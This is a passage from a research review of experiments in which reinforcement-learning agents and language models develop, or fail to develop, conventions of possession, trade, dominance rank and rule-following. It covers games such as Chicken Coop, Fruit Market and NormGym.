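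Of the usual explanations of food sharing, Garbus and Pollack say this most closely matches tolerated theft, with the lost trade taking the place of what an owner would lose by defending its food. But Pink could have kept its greens indefinitely, because nobody can take food from another agent's stock. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* counts a transfer as food sharing only if the holder allows it even though it could have kept the food, and Pink's gift meets this condition. The harassment model described by Jaeggi and Gurven may be a better match. In that model, a beggar takes up the owner's feeding time, and the owner gives up some food to get rid of the beggar.

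The test shows that Orange's behaviour depended on the gift, but not that Orange was threatening anyone. An agent that goes wherever it is most likely to find food on the ground would behave the same way. The test also covered only one group, and tolerated theft appeared in only 4 of the 15 groups trained with the full night penalty.

### Leaving food alone for other reasons

In the groups that formed two pairs, each pair usually traded while the other left its food alone, even though the researchers' thefts showed that an outsider could often have taken it. Garbus and Pollack suspect that stealing stopped being worthwhile once both pairs had learned to trade. An agent with a partner nearby can earn 4.5 points by swapping with it, and would have to give up that swap to go after another agent's food. This could explain behavior that looks like respect for property.

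Pink's gift is no better as evidence against ownership, because an agent that lets food go may still be its recognised owner, giving up something it hardly needs. An experimenter could test for an ownership rule by changing only which agent came first, as in the baboon experiment.

The Trading Game would allow this. After training, the experimenter would give Pink and Orange the same amount of fruit and no greens, except for half a unit that one of them carries. The experimenter would then have that agent put the greens down in view of the other, and place both agents at equal distances from the food. The greens would now be worth 4.5 points to either agent. Pink would carry them first in half the trials and Orange in the other half. Agents in this game move one after another, so the experimenter should also vary who moves first. If the previous holder usually gets the greens back, the agents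 are responding to its earlier possession. If Pink gets them whichever agent held them, Pink is probably quicker or bolder.

Further trials could give the previous holder a large stock of greens. Tolerated theft predicts that this holder will then let the other agent have the half unit. Moving the food farther from the other agent would show how much distance alone protects the food.

The equal stocks also matter because respect for ownership can depend on how equal holdings are. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) defines ownership as respect for possession, and models a strategy of leaving others' possessions alone but retaliating against thieves. Among equally strong players, this strategy is stable when holdings are fairly similar but fails when they are very unequal. So if a starving agent takes food from a rich one, we can't conclude that it would ignore ownership under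 other conditions.

A previous holder might also get its food back because the other agent is avoiding the consequences of taking it. *Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) shows that caution in thieves and aggression in owners can reinforce each other until ownership is secure, even though defence does little to stop any particular theft. The Trading Game has no weapons, but an agent that steals from its partner may lose a night's trade. The experimenter could check for this by repeating the test with two agents that never trade with each other.

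### Limits and later work

The agents often failed to trade with anyone but their usual partner. When Garbus and Pollack kept the partners away from the fire, some of the remaining agents swapped nearly as much as before, but many swapped nothing. Exchange also depended on the amount of food. With too little, agents would eat it before they could trade, and with too much, they could gather fruit one day and greens the next without trading. Pairs needed up to four days of training to trade reliably, and runs with eight agents needed up to ten. Garbus and Pollack (2024) published a journal version in *Artificial Life*.

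People have turned taking from one another into trade. *Learning to Respect Property by Refashioning Theft into Trade* describes people who could freely steal from one another, some of whom developed a convention of "mutual taking". Simulations using software agents with simple rules for reciprocity had not predicted this. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (2018), people foraged with varying luck in a virtual world, then could take food from others or give it to them. A summary on Altmetric, a site that tracks discussion of research, reports that taking declined as they formed reciprocal relationships.

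Agents can find it much harder to learn to leave things for others when they can't see the benefit. In a task from *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), each agent has a door to open and has to put down a key so that another can use it. The recipient gets no signal that the key was a gift. Learning to give was easier for Pink, because Orange moved out of the way as soon as Pink put down the greens.

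The most relevant recent experiment adds farming. In *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could carry seeds and water, remove weeds and harvest plants. The most rewarding plant did badly unless agents tended it. Small groups learned to farm when wild food was scarce and the discount factor was high (0.999). They then moved much less, which one would expect of agents with a productive plot whether or not others respected it.

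In larger groups, farming broke down because some agents exploited plants that others had tended. Tending a plant evidently did not give a farmer a secure claim to the harvest. Farming became stable when Hamon and colleagues added ways for it to pass from one generation to the next, which they describe as a "firewall" against cheaters. Such a mechanism can sustain farming without a rule that the crop belongs to whoever grew it.

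*TerraLingua* (2026), which studied a simulated society of language-model agents, found that aggression and dominance, including repeated attacks on agents that entered defended territory, were most common when resources were abundant. Tolerated theft would predict less defence under abundance, because each unit of food matters less. But abundance also gives agents more time to guard territory, since they don't have to search for their next meal. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about people defending territory, so their behaviour may not come from rewards in the simulation.

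## Dominance hierarchies: yielding to an individual instead of an owner

Agents in the foraging world could tell one another apart, so an agent might give up food because of who its rival was, regardless of who had held the food first. Animals that live in groups often settle disputes this way. In each pair, the subordinate animal usually yields the resource to the dominant one, and these relationships together form a dominance hierarchy, or pecking order. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 groups of six agents in a game of repeated contests, and the groups formed hierarchies without being programmed to. Yielding by rank avoids fights just as well as yielding to the first holder, but it ignores who came first.

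### A contest with nothing to hold

The game, Chicken Coop, has no map. In each episode, the program splits the six agents into three random pairs. Each agent sees only its opponent's number and plays Hawk or Dove once before the episode ends.

| Reward to the agent playing | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −10 | 5 |
| Dove | −2 | 0 |

A pair does best when one agent fights and the other yields, for a joint reward of 3. Two Doves get nothing.

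Each agent has its own network and learns from its own reward with PPO, the algorithm the foraging agents also used. The networks update every 512 episodes, and any two agents meet about 100 times between updates. The agents never see other pairs' contests. An agent's only record of its past meetings with a rival is their effect on its network.

The rewards push each pair towards an unequal relationship. If an opponent plays Hawk with probability p, playing Hawk earns 5 − 15p on average and playing Dove earns −2p. The two are equal when p is 5/13, or about 38%. Untrained agents play Hawk about half the time, so both members of a pair do better with Dove and become less aggressive. Suppose one happens to drop to 35% while the other is still at 42%. The more aggressive agent then does better with Hawk, and the less aggressive one with Dove. Each update therefore widens the gap, until one agent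 nearly always fights and the other nearly always yields.

### Measuring the hierarchy

Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness as the share of rounds in which it plays Hawk. The rapport between two agents is the difference in their aggressiveness when they meet each other. If one plays Hawk in 90% of these meetings and the other in 20%, their rapport is 0.7. A rapport above 0.55 counts as a dominance relationship.

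In the four sample groups that the paper examines closely, every pair formed a dominance relationship. The agents settled at roughly evenly spaced levels of overall aggressiveness, because an agent that dominates three of its five rivals plays Hawk in about 60% of its rounds.

Six agents make 15 pairs, and since either member of a pair can be dominant, there are 32,768 possible hierarchies. Only 720 of these are linear, meaning that the agents can be ranked so that each dominates every agent below it. The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, 17 of which contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. If the groups had picked linear orders at random, we would expect about 250 different hierarchies, so which agent ends up on top seems to be a matter of chance.

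However, the 15 relationships within a group did not form independently. If they had, only about 2% of groups would have been linear. A likely reason is that an agent uses the same network against all its opponents, so learning to fight one makes it a little more likely to fight the rest. Biologists call a similar pattern in animals the winner effect, in which winning one contest raises the chance of winning the next. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* (Kura, Broom and Kandler, 2016) describes earlier simulations in which winner effects alone produced linear hierarchies. Leimar and McNamara note that such effects are common in animals but not universal.

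Rachum and colleagues also compared their agents with published data on 20 groups of twelve male mice. They measured rank linearity, the probability that a single individual occupies a given rank instead of sharing a stretch of ranks with others in a cycle. In both the agents and the mice, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. This similarity is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because the researchers chose the learning rate for this comparison to make the agents resemble the mice as closely as possible, and because an individual at either end of a hierarchy can form a cycle only with neighbours on one side.

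How long a hierarchy lasts depends on the learning rate. At the low rate of the main experiment, groups converged on one hierarchy and kept it. In preliminary runs with higher rates, agents held a rank for a number of updates and then moved to another.

### Recognising the opponent

To test whether the agents needed to recognise one another, Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's number with a random one in a fixed share of observations. They tried eleven shares, from none to all, and trained ten groups at each. Rapport between agents increased with the reliability of the numbers.

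Some pairs can have a high rapport even if the agents can't recognise each other. Suppose two of the six agents always play Hawk and the other four always play Dove. A Dove player meets a Hawk player in 40% of its rounds, just enough to make yielding worthwhile. A Hawk player meets the other Hawk player in only 20% of its rounds, so it does best to keep fighting. *Behavioural specialization and learning in social networks* discusses this kind of polarisation, which evolution favours more strongly in smaller groups. But only 8 of the 15 pairs have a dominant member, and the two Hawk players fight whenever they meet. To settle all 15 disputes peacefully, agents have to treat different opponents differently.

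### Passing the hierarchy to newcomers

Rachum and colleagues tested whether a hierarchy could persist after most of its members were replaced. They trained ten groups until hierarchies had formed, then kept up to four agents from each and replaced the rest with untrained agents, each of which took the number of the agent it replaced. After training the newcomers, they checked how many of the relationships between newcomers matched those between the agents whose numbers they had taken. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

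The experienced agents could not show newcomers how to treat other newcomers. But suppose the previous agent 3 dominated everyone. The experienced agents still play Dove against the number 3, so the newcomer with that number learns to play Hawk against them. If its aggression carries over to other opponents, it will tend to dominate the other newcomers too. A newcomer with a low-ranking number learns to play Dove instead, and will tend to yield to other newcomers if that habit carries over.

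Experienced agents treat two newcomers the same if both newcomers' numbers rank between their own, so chance decides which of the two dominates. If chance settles all such ties and the other newcomers always follow the old order, the median match is five of six relationships, or 83%. That is close to the observed 80%, so this mechanism may be enough to explain the result.

Each newcomer thus tends to get the rank of the agent it replaced, although it has never beaten anyone. Like ownership in the Bourgeois model, rank in Chicken Coop is a convention that doesn't reflect differences in strength.

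### When a high-ranking agent meets a low-ranking holder

An agent following a rank rule yields to particular individuals wherever it meets them, while an agent following a possession rule yields to whoever was there first. Suppose A outranks B, B outranks C, and B already holds a patch of fruit. If A arrives, B yields under the rank rule, but A yields under the possession rule. If C arrives, it yields under both.

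| Holder | Newcomer | Who gets the patch by rank | Who gets the patch by possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | A |
| A | C | A | A |
| B | C | B | B |
| B | A | A | B |
| C | A | A | C |
| C | B | B | C |

The two rules predict the same outcome when the holder outranks the newcomer, so watching a high-ranking agent keep its patch doesn't show which rule the agents follow. When A finds the lower-ranking C on a patch, C leaves under the rank rule and A leaves under the possession rule. If A follows rank and C follows possession, neither leaves and they fight, and each loses 10 under the Chicken Coop rewards.

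The rules also divide rewards differently. If all pairs meet equally often and each agent is the holder half the time, everyone averages 1.5 under the possession rule. Under the rank rule, A averages 5, B 1.5 and C −2. C would gain if everyone switched to the possession rule, but it can't cause that switch alone, because as long as A always fights, C loses 10 if it defends its patch and only 2 if it leaves.

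An observer can easily confuse yielding to an individual with yielding to an owner. According to *The centennial of the pecking order*, a review of animal research, the field has come to define dominance by lopsided outcomes of aggressive encounters. By that definition, if a population respected possession, C would look dominant to a biologist who watched it only on its own patch. To tell the two rules apart, the biologist would also have to see the same two animals on each other's patches.

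### What each rule requires

To learn a rank rule, agents need to recognise individuals and meet them often enough to learn how each behaves. To learn a possession rule, they need to see who the holder is. The environments in earlier sections differ in which of these conditions they meet.

| Environment | Can agents recognise a rival across episodes? | Can they see who holds a claim? |
|---|---|---|
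| Commons game | No, all rivals look the same | No |
| Territory games | No, agents change colours between episodes | Yes, from the paint |
| Foraging world with a campfire | Yes | Only while an agent carries the food |
| Chicken Coop | Yes | There is nothing to claim |

Rank is therefore a serious alternative explanation for yielding in the foraging world, but not for a stable border in the commons game.

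The two rules also need different kinds of agreement. With rank, a group of six needs 15 separate agreements, one for each pair, but each pair can reach its own independently. With possession, one rule covers every meeting, but all six agents have to adopt the same version of it. If half the group plays Hawk as holder and the other half plays Hawk as newcomer, many meetings will end in a fight.

### Learners that receive an owner cue

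In *Overcoming the Tragedy of the Commune in the Hawk-Dove game*, De Beule (2012) gave simple learners a direct cue before each contest, telling one agent that it was "first" and the other that it was "second". The prize was worth 2 and the penalty for fighting was 3.

Each agent kept a score for every combination of cue and action, and chose each action with probability proportional to its score. After a contest, it slightly reduced both scores for the cue it had received, then added its reward to the score of the action it had chosen. Suppose an agent starts with scores of 10 for both Hawk and Dove when it is "first", and loses 1% of each score per contest. If it plays Hawk as "first" and its opponent yields, it gets a reward of 2.5, which includes a constant that De Beule added to keep rewards from falling below zero. Its Hawk score rises to 12.4 and its Dove score falls to 9.9, so its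 chance of playing Hawk the next time it is "first" rises from 50% to 56%.

Groups of these learners did not always reach a shared rule, because agents stopped exploring as their scores stabilised, and some had by then settled on different rules. When De Beule kept replacing old agents with new ones, a shared convention emerged under favourable learning settings, because the newcomers were still exploring and tended to adopt whichever rule was becoming common. Newcomers in Chicken Coop could also learn a convention from agents that already followed it.

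The shared rule could be either Bourgeois or its reverse, in which the agent labelled "second" wins. The labels did not affect the prize's value or the chance of winning, so nothing favoured the first arrival. The experiment therefore shows that reward learners can use an owner cue to avoid fights, but not that they tend to favour the owner.

In the host-and-visitor simulations by Foley and colleagues, the reverse rule often developed from something like rank. In most groups that ended up with the rule, visitors first sought out one or a few hosts that always yielded, much like high-ranking animals that look for subordinates. When these hosts began to visit one another, they learned to fight as visitors, and the rest of the group then adopted the reverse rule.

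Foley and colleagues warn that severe scarcity could change this result. *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022) concludes that ownership norms rarely evolve when little is at stake. They predominate when the stakes are high, but then they are no longer purely a convention. This complicates territory experiments, because if a patch is made more valuable to its holder, more owners should win, but partly for a reason unrelated to arriving first.

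### Unreliable cues and competing conventions

De Beule's agents always received the correct label. In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) works out when it makes sense to follow a less reliable signal in a game like Chicken Coop. Whether the signal is to yield or to fight, the agent must expect its opponent to make the opposite choice often enough.

With the rewards of Chicken Coop, an agent should fight only if its opponent fights less than 38% of the time. Suppose each agent independently mistakes its role in 20% of contests. When an agent believes it is the owner, there is a 32% chance that its opponent believes the same, so it should still fight. If the error rate rises to 30%, that chance is 42%, and an agent that believes it is the owner should yield. An owner-wins rule then breaks down, even though each agent is still right about its role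 in 70% of contests.

Even when ownership is perfectly clear, agents could use another cue to settle contests. Herrmann and Skyrms (2025) note in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions* that contestants could avoid fights just as well by letting the one with the longer thumb win. In their simulations, a growing population begins with agents that always play Hawk or always play Dove, and new strategies based on randomly assigned traits appear over time. Two agents that use the same trait in the same way average 2 points each, while two that use different traits average 1.5, the same as in the original mixture of Hawks and Doves.

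More than three quarters of the population followed the same convention in 5.6% of runs after 100 rounds and in 26.2% after 600. Being invented first helped a convention succeed, but in a separate set of runs, 40.6% of the successful conventions had appeared later.

The conventions that Herrmann and Skyrms simulate work more like rank than ownership, although ownership is their motivating example. An agent keeps its thumb length for life, so one with a long thumb wins most of its contests wherever they take place, whereas the holder of a patch can lose that role by leaving.

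A small change to Chicken Coop would test whether rank or possession decides a contest. Each agent would see which of the two was the holder as well as the opponent's number, and the program would choose the holder at random in every episode. After training, the experimenter would compare how often a low-ranking agent yields as holder and as newcomer. If it yields equally often in both roles, rank decides the contest. If it fights as holder and yields as newcomer against every opponent, the group has learned to respect possession. Use of the holder cue might spread faster, since an agent could learn about it from every contest but meets any particular rival in only a fifth of them. The group would still have to agree whether the holder or the newcomer wins.

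### Rank and ownership in language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about rank and property, so they don't need to discover either through trial and error. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had pairs of models rate the sentiment of film reviews, see each other's ratings and then choose whether to revise their own. When one copy of GPT-4.1 nano had the role of senior expert and another had the role of junior trainee, the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%.

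The label had no such effect when it conflicted with ability. When Barkett paired GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and made the weaker model the senior, both deferred in about 75% of trials. These are small or old models by the standards of late 2026. Deferring to an expert's opinion also differs from giving up a resource, because the expert may be right, whereas an opponent's number in Chicken Coop contains no information about its ability.

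In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 ownership disputes to 108 people in China and 24 configurations of language models, and asked each to divide 100 points among the claimants. In one story, someone uncovers a piece of amber, but a wave carries it off before they can pick it up, and another person later finds and takes it. People typically gave all 100 points to the later finder. The models fell into two groups, one typically giving the later finder 40 points and the other 70, so both put more weight than people did on discovering something without taking possession of it.

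The models also allocated an average of 16 points more to a later holder when others acknowledged that holder as the owner than when they did not, while people allocated about 4 points less. Agents built on such models might therefore treat a claim as stronger when bystanders endorse it. But the models had nothing to gain or lose by their answers, and a model that awards the amber to someone else in a story might still take it in a game that rewards taking it.

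## Worlds where rules or group punishment protect holdings

In the games described so far, an agent kept its holdings only if it could defend them or if the others had something better to do than take them. In other worlds, the program makes theft impossible or automatically fines the offender, or other agents punish the offender. These protections enforce ownership, but an agent has learned to respect it only if it leaves another's goods alone when it could take them and would gain by it. Enforced and learned ownership look identical while the protection lasts, and researchers have almost never removed the protection after training to tell them apart.

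### Fruit that nobody can steal

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a game called Fruit Market. Five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers gather fruit for 1,000 steps. An Apple Farmer standing at a ripe apple tree always picks two apples, but at a banana tree it has only a 5% chance per step of picking anything. It gets 8 points for eating a banana and 1 for an apple. Banana Farmers have the opposite skills and rewards, so both groups do best by picking the fruit they are good at picking and trading it for the other.

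Picked fruit goes into the agent's inventory, where no other player can take it. The game has no beam, and its 28 actions cover only moving, eating and making or cancelling offers. Nobody owns the trees, and fruit still on them isn't protected. But two players can't stand on the same square, so an agent at a tree has it to itself until it walks away.

An agent offers a trade, such as two apples for one banana, with a single action, and can give or ask for up to three of each fruit. The offer stays visible to players within four squares until the agent trades, cancels or changes it. After each step, the program looks for nearby players whose offers each give at least as much as the other asks. It favours the most generous partner, then the nearest, and swaps the smallest amounts that satisfy both. If one agent offers two apples for a banana and the other wants only one apple for its banana,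 they swap one apple for one banana. Both transfers happen at once, so neither agent can take the other's fruit without giving its own.

Agents soon learned to trade. With equal numbers of apple and banana trees, they tried several rates before settling on three apples for three bananas. After 100 million steps of training, they made about 200 exchanges per episode, and both kinds of farmer earned about 1,000 points each.

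Prices followed supply. When the researchers doubled the number of apple trees, three apples bought two bananas, and when they doubled the number of banana trees instead, two apples bought three bananas. Every rate on offer, from one-for-three to three-for-one, was better than eating one's own fruit, so the rules didn't force this result. Demand mattered much less. Multiplying the Banana Farmers' reward for apples by five changed neither the price nor the number of apples picked.

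Some agents became merchants. On one map, walls separated an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a neutral region between them, but players could trade across the walls. When Johanson and colleagues cut the number of trees in the neutral region to a quarter, the Apple Farmers there bought 37% of the apples they acquired. They typically traded one banana for three apples on one side and two apples for three bananas on the other, rates that turn one banana into four and a half.

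### What secure holdings make learnable

A merchant carrying goods and a farmer waiting for a buyer both hold food that other agents would gain from eating. Suppose an Apple Farmer has three apples and expects to swap them for three bananas in 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bananas are worth 19.6 now, while eating the apples is worth 3. If thieves had a 5% chance of emptying the farmer's inventory at each step, waiting would be worth 7.0. At 10% it would be worth only 2.4, and the farmer should eat the apples at once. It would then have nothing to sell, so it could never learn that selling brings more reward.

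Agents also lose little by experimenting when their holdings are secure. An agent whose offer gets no answer loses one step but keeps its fruit, whereas an agent that puts an apple on the ground loses the apple unless it can retrieve it before another agent does.

Johanson and colleagues tested this difference by training new populations without the offer system. Agents in one population could drop fruit on the ground, and agents in another could hand a piece to the nearest player. Both actions allow trade, but they also let an agent take the fruit and give nothing back. The agents tried these actions briefly, then stopped using them.

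The temptation to eat their own fruit, rather than theft, probably kept these agents from learning to swap. The researchers point out that an agent that has just dropped an apple does best in the short run to pick it up and eat it. A swap can happen by chance only if a nearby partner with the right fruit resists the same temptation at the same moment. The agents in the campfire world did learn to swap food left on the ground, but they ate automatically in small portions, so they often had food to spare.

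Even with a safe inventory, agents needed a reason to carry fruit. Fruit Market normally provides one by penalizing an agent 1 point per step once it has gone 30 steps without eating. Without this penalty, agents carried less than one piece of each fruit on average, which was too little for them to learn what offers did.

These agents show that trade can develop once property is secure, but since none of them could violate property, they are not evidence that agents can learn to respect it.

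### Learning from who gets punished

A group can protect its members' holdings by punishing thieves, but a bystander in the Territory games has little reason to shoot a thief unless it wants the thief's walls. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave their agents another reason to punish by rewarding them for punishing whatever the group punishes.

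1. Whenever an agent has another within range of its beam, the program records what it sees and whether it fires. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval.
2. All agents receive these records, including those of encounters they didn't see.
3. Each agent uses them to train a classifier, a separate neural network that predicts from a single image whether the group would fire.
4. An agent gets a bonus for firing when its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for firing when it doesn't. It can see the prediction before it acts.
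5. After 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game, the researchers stop training the classifier. The agent itself keeps learning.

The designers give agents a reason to punish but don't specify which behaviours to punish. If agents happen to fire at others for one kind of behaviour slightly more often early in training, the classifiers learn the pattern and the bonus strengthens it. The targets then learn to behave differently, because an agent hit a second time within 50 steps loses 10 points and is removed from the game for 25 steps.

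Vinitsky and colleagues used two Melting Pot games. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting only one. But half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. In a version of Clean Up, apples grow best if agents concentrate on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, an agent's colour shows which kind of work it did last, and an agent that eats without working tends to turn grey.

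In both games, the new agents earned more reward as a group than ordinary A3C learners, even after subtracting the penalties they received. In the berry game, the most common colour came to cover more than half the sites on average. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in Clean Up, so the gain must have come from a change in whom the agents shot and when. Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than those with the full records.

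The rules that emerged weren't always good ones. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

The groups enforced a planting colour or a cleaning task and punished free riders, but none of these rules concerned who may harvest which plant. Punishing grey agents comes closest to enforcing a harvest right, because it amounts to a rule that those who eat must also work. But an agent that has worked may eat any berry, including one that another agent has just planted.

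These classifiers would also have struggled to learn a rule about prior claims, because they judge a single image and a painted wall in Territory shows only its latest claimant. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that using single images limits the classifiers to rules with a visible cue. They suggest using short video clips instead, which would let a classifier distinguish a theft from a first claim if the clip included the moment of painting.

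### Rules that a newcomer has to discover

A newcomer to an established group may be able to learn its rules by watching members follow and break them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn this way by assuming from the start that the group shares some rules and that most members follow them. The agents learned rules for managing resources, among others, and groups could agree on a set of rules even if their members began with different beliefs. The built-in assumption that rules exist is a large part of what selfish learners lack.

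*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can discover an unfamiliar rule. The model is a newcomer to a small grid world, such as a café, with up to nine other agents controlled by a program. It has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving, each worth 10 points. One of 50 hidden rules is in force. Agents can break the rule, but an offender loses 20 points and is marked with a red cross for one step. The rules are deliberately arbitrary so that the model can't recall them from its training data.

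The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. The group includes at least one agent that ignores the rule, so the newcomer can see others being punished. The newcomer then takes its final belief about the rule into new episodes, three in the same café and three in another setting. In each test, the shortest route to the goals would break the rule. A run counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the rule.

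No rule gives an agent a lasting claim to something it reached first, but several regulate access:

- Twelve access rules close a zone, some of the doors or some of the seats to everyone.
- Sixteen queueing rules prescribe the shape of a line at a counter. Agents join at the back and wait for the square ahead to empty, so they do yield to earlier arrivals.
- Eleven allocation rules assign doors or seats by social group, prescribe the order in which seats fill up, or limit who can be in a zone together.

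One of the allocation rules allows only one agent at a time into a marked zone. In the tests, the newcomer approaches an occupied zone and has to wait for the occupant, which leaves once the newcomer reaches the edge. The occupant's claim ends when it leaves, so the rule doesn't protect an unguarded holding.

The other eleven rules tell agents how or when to move. The table shows the percentage of successful runs in the familiar café.

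| Newcomer | Access | Movement | Queueing | Allocation | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human result for each rule | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 |

The human row covers only 25 of the rules and mainly shows that people can solve the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it knew the rule, so its main difficulty was finding the rule rather than following it. Changing the setting made little difference to the strongest model, Claude Opus 5, which succeeded in 51.3% of runs elsewhere.

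The models learned mostly from their own punishments. Their beliefs improved less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they watched others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without being punished, but it changed its belief only after its own next punishment. If models learned property rules this way, a newcomer would usually have to be punished for taking something before it learned not to.

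The models also believed in rules that didn't exist. In Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the rules had no basis in the real ones, and these invented rules were most often about zones or regions. A model that stays out of an area may therefore be obeying a ban it invented, which an observer could mistake for respect for the occupant.

Li and colleagues also tried to train the ability directly. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some rules and tested it on different rules of the same type. Its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

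### Taking the protection away

None of the three experiments shows whether agents trained under these systems would leave others' goods alone if the protection disappeared, because the researchers trained new agents for each comparison instead of changing the rules for agents they had already trained.

| | Fruit Market | Public sanctions | NormGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | The program rules out theft | Other agents fire beams | An automatic fine |
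| Can an agent break the rule? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with weaker or no protection | New agents that had to drop or hand over fruit | New agents without the motive to punish as a group | New agents trained without fines |
| Protection removed after training | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Leibo and colleagues removed a penalty after training in their tests with the "good partners" in the orchard rooms. But those agents had stopped learning and couldn't see that the penalty was gone, so they couldn't react, and any agent that had learned to avoid a penalty would pass such a test.

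In the public-sanctions experiment, Vinitsky and colleagues also let the classifiers keep training in Clean Up. The group's reward rose sharply at first and then fell. The researchers suggest that once agents had stopped committing an offence, the classifiers may have no longer received examples of its punishment and stopped classifying it as punishable, so the offence returned. If so, the agents had complied only while the group punished offenders. The researchers couldn't confirm this, and they also suggest that the classifiers may have learned to recommend punishing cooperative agents.

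A direct test would switch off a trained group's beams and let the agents keep learning. Selfish learners should eventually return to free riding, but the speed of the change would still be informative, particularly if some rules outlasted others that had required agents to give up just as much reward.

NormGym compares agents trained with and without fines. Li and colleagues trained separate networks for each rule with deep Q-learning, the method behind the agents in Gathering and the commons game. Without fines for violations and collisions, one network design reached all its goals in the familiar café, but it did so without breaking the rule in only 6.7% of runs. With both fines, that share rose only to 8.0%, and the agents reached about a tenth of their goals. They spent more than half their steps waiting, and in nearly a fifth of runs they did nothing else. An agent that never moves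 never takes anyone's property, so a count of thefts would make these agents look more law-abiding than they are.

Language models are better suited to a test without retraining, because their instructions describe the penalty. In NormGym's final tests, the instructions still include the 20-point fine and a request to comply with the rule. The fine cancels the reward for both goals, so a model that has found the rule gains nothing by breaking it. Its score shows whether it has found the rule and can follow it, but not what it would do if breaking the rule increased its reward.

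Li and colleagues could find out by removing the fine and the request to comply while leaving the model's belief about the rule in place. To test for ownership, they would also need a new rule that reserves a seat for the agent that took it first, even while that agent is at the counter. The newcomer should have a reason to prefer that seat, such as a shorter walk. If it still chose another seat, but readily took the preferred one when nobody had claimed it, it would be giving up reward because of a prior claim. A model might have learned that restraint from human writing about property rather than in the café, so the researchers should include newcomers that had never seen the rule enforced.

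Fruit Market would need a bigger change, because its agents have no action for taking fruit from others. If the designers added one that had no effect during training but worked afterwards, the agents would probably have learned to ignore it. Their inventories would then stay safe for a while, because no agent had yet learned that theft had become possible. Johanson and colleagues note that they did not study how a trained population adapts when its world changes. The closest existing test is the last round of Janssen and colleagues' experiment, in which people played without the earlier private plots and fines.
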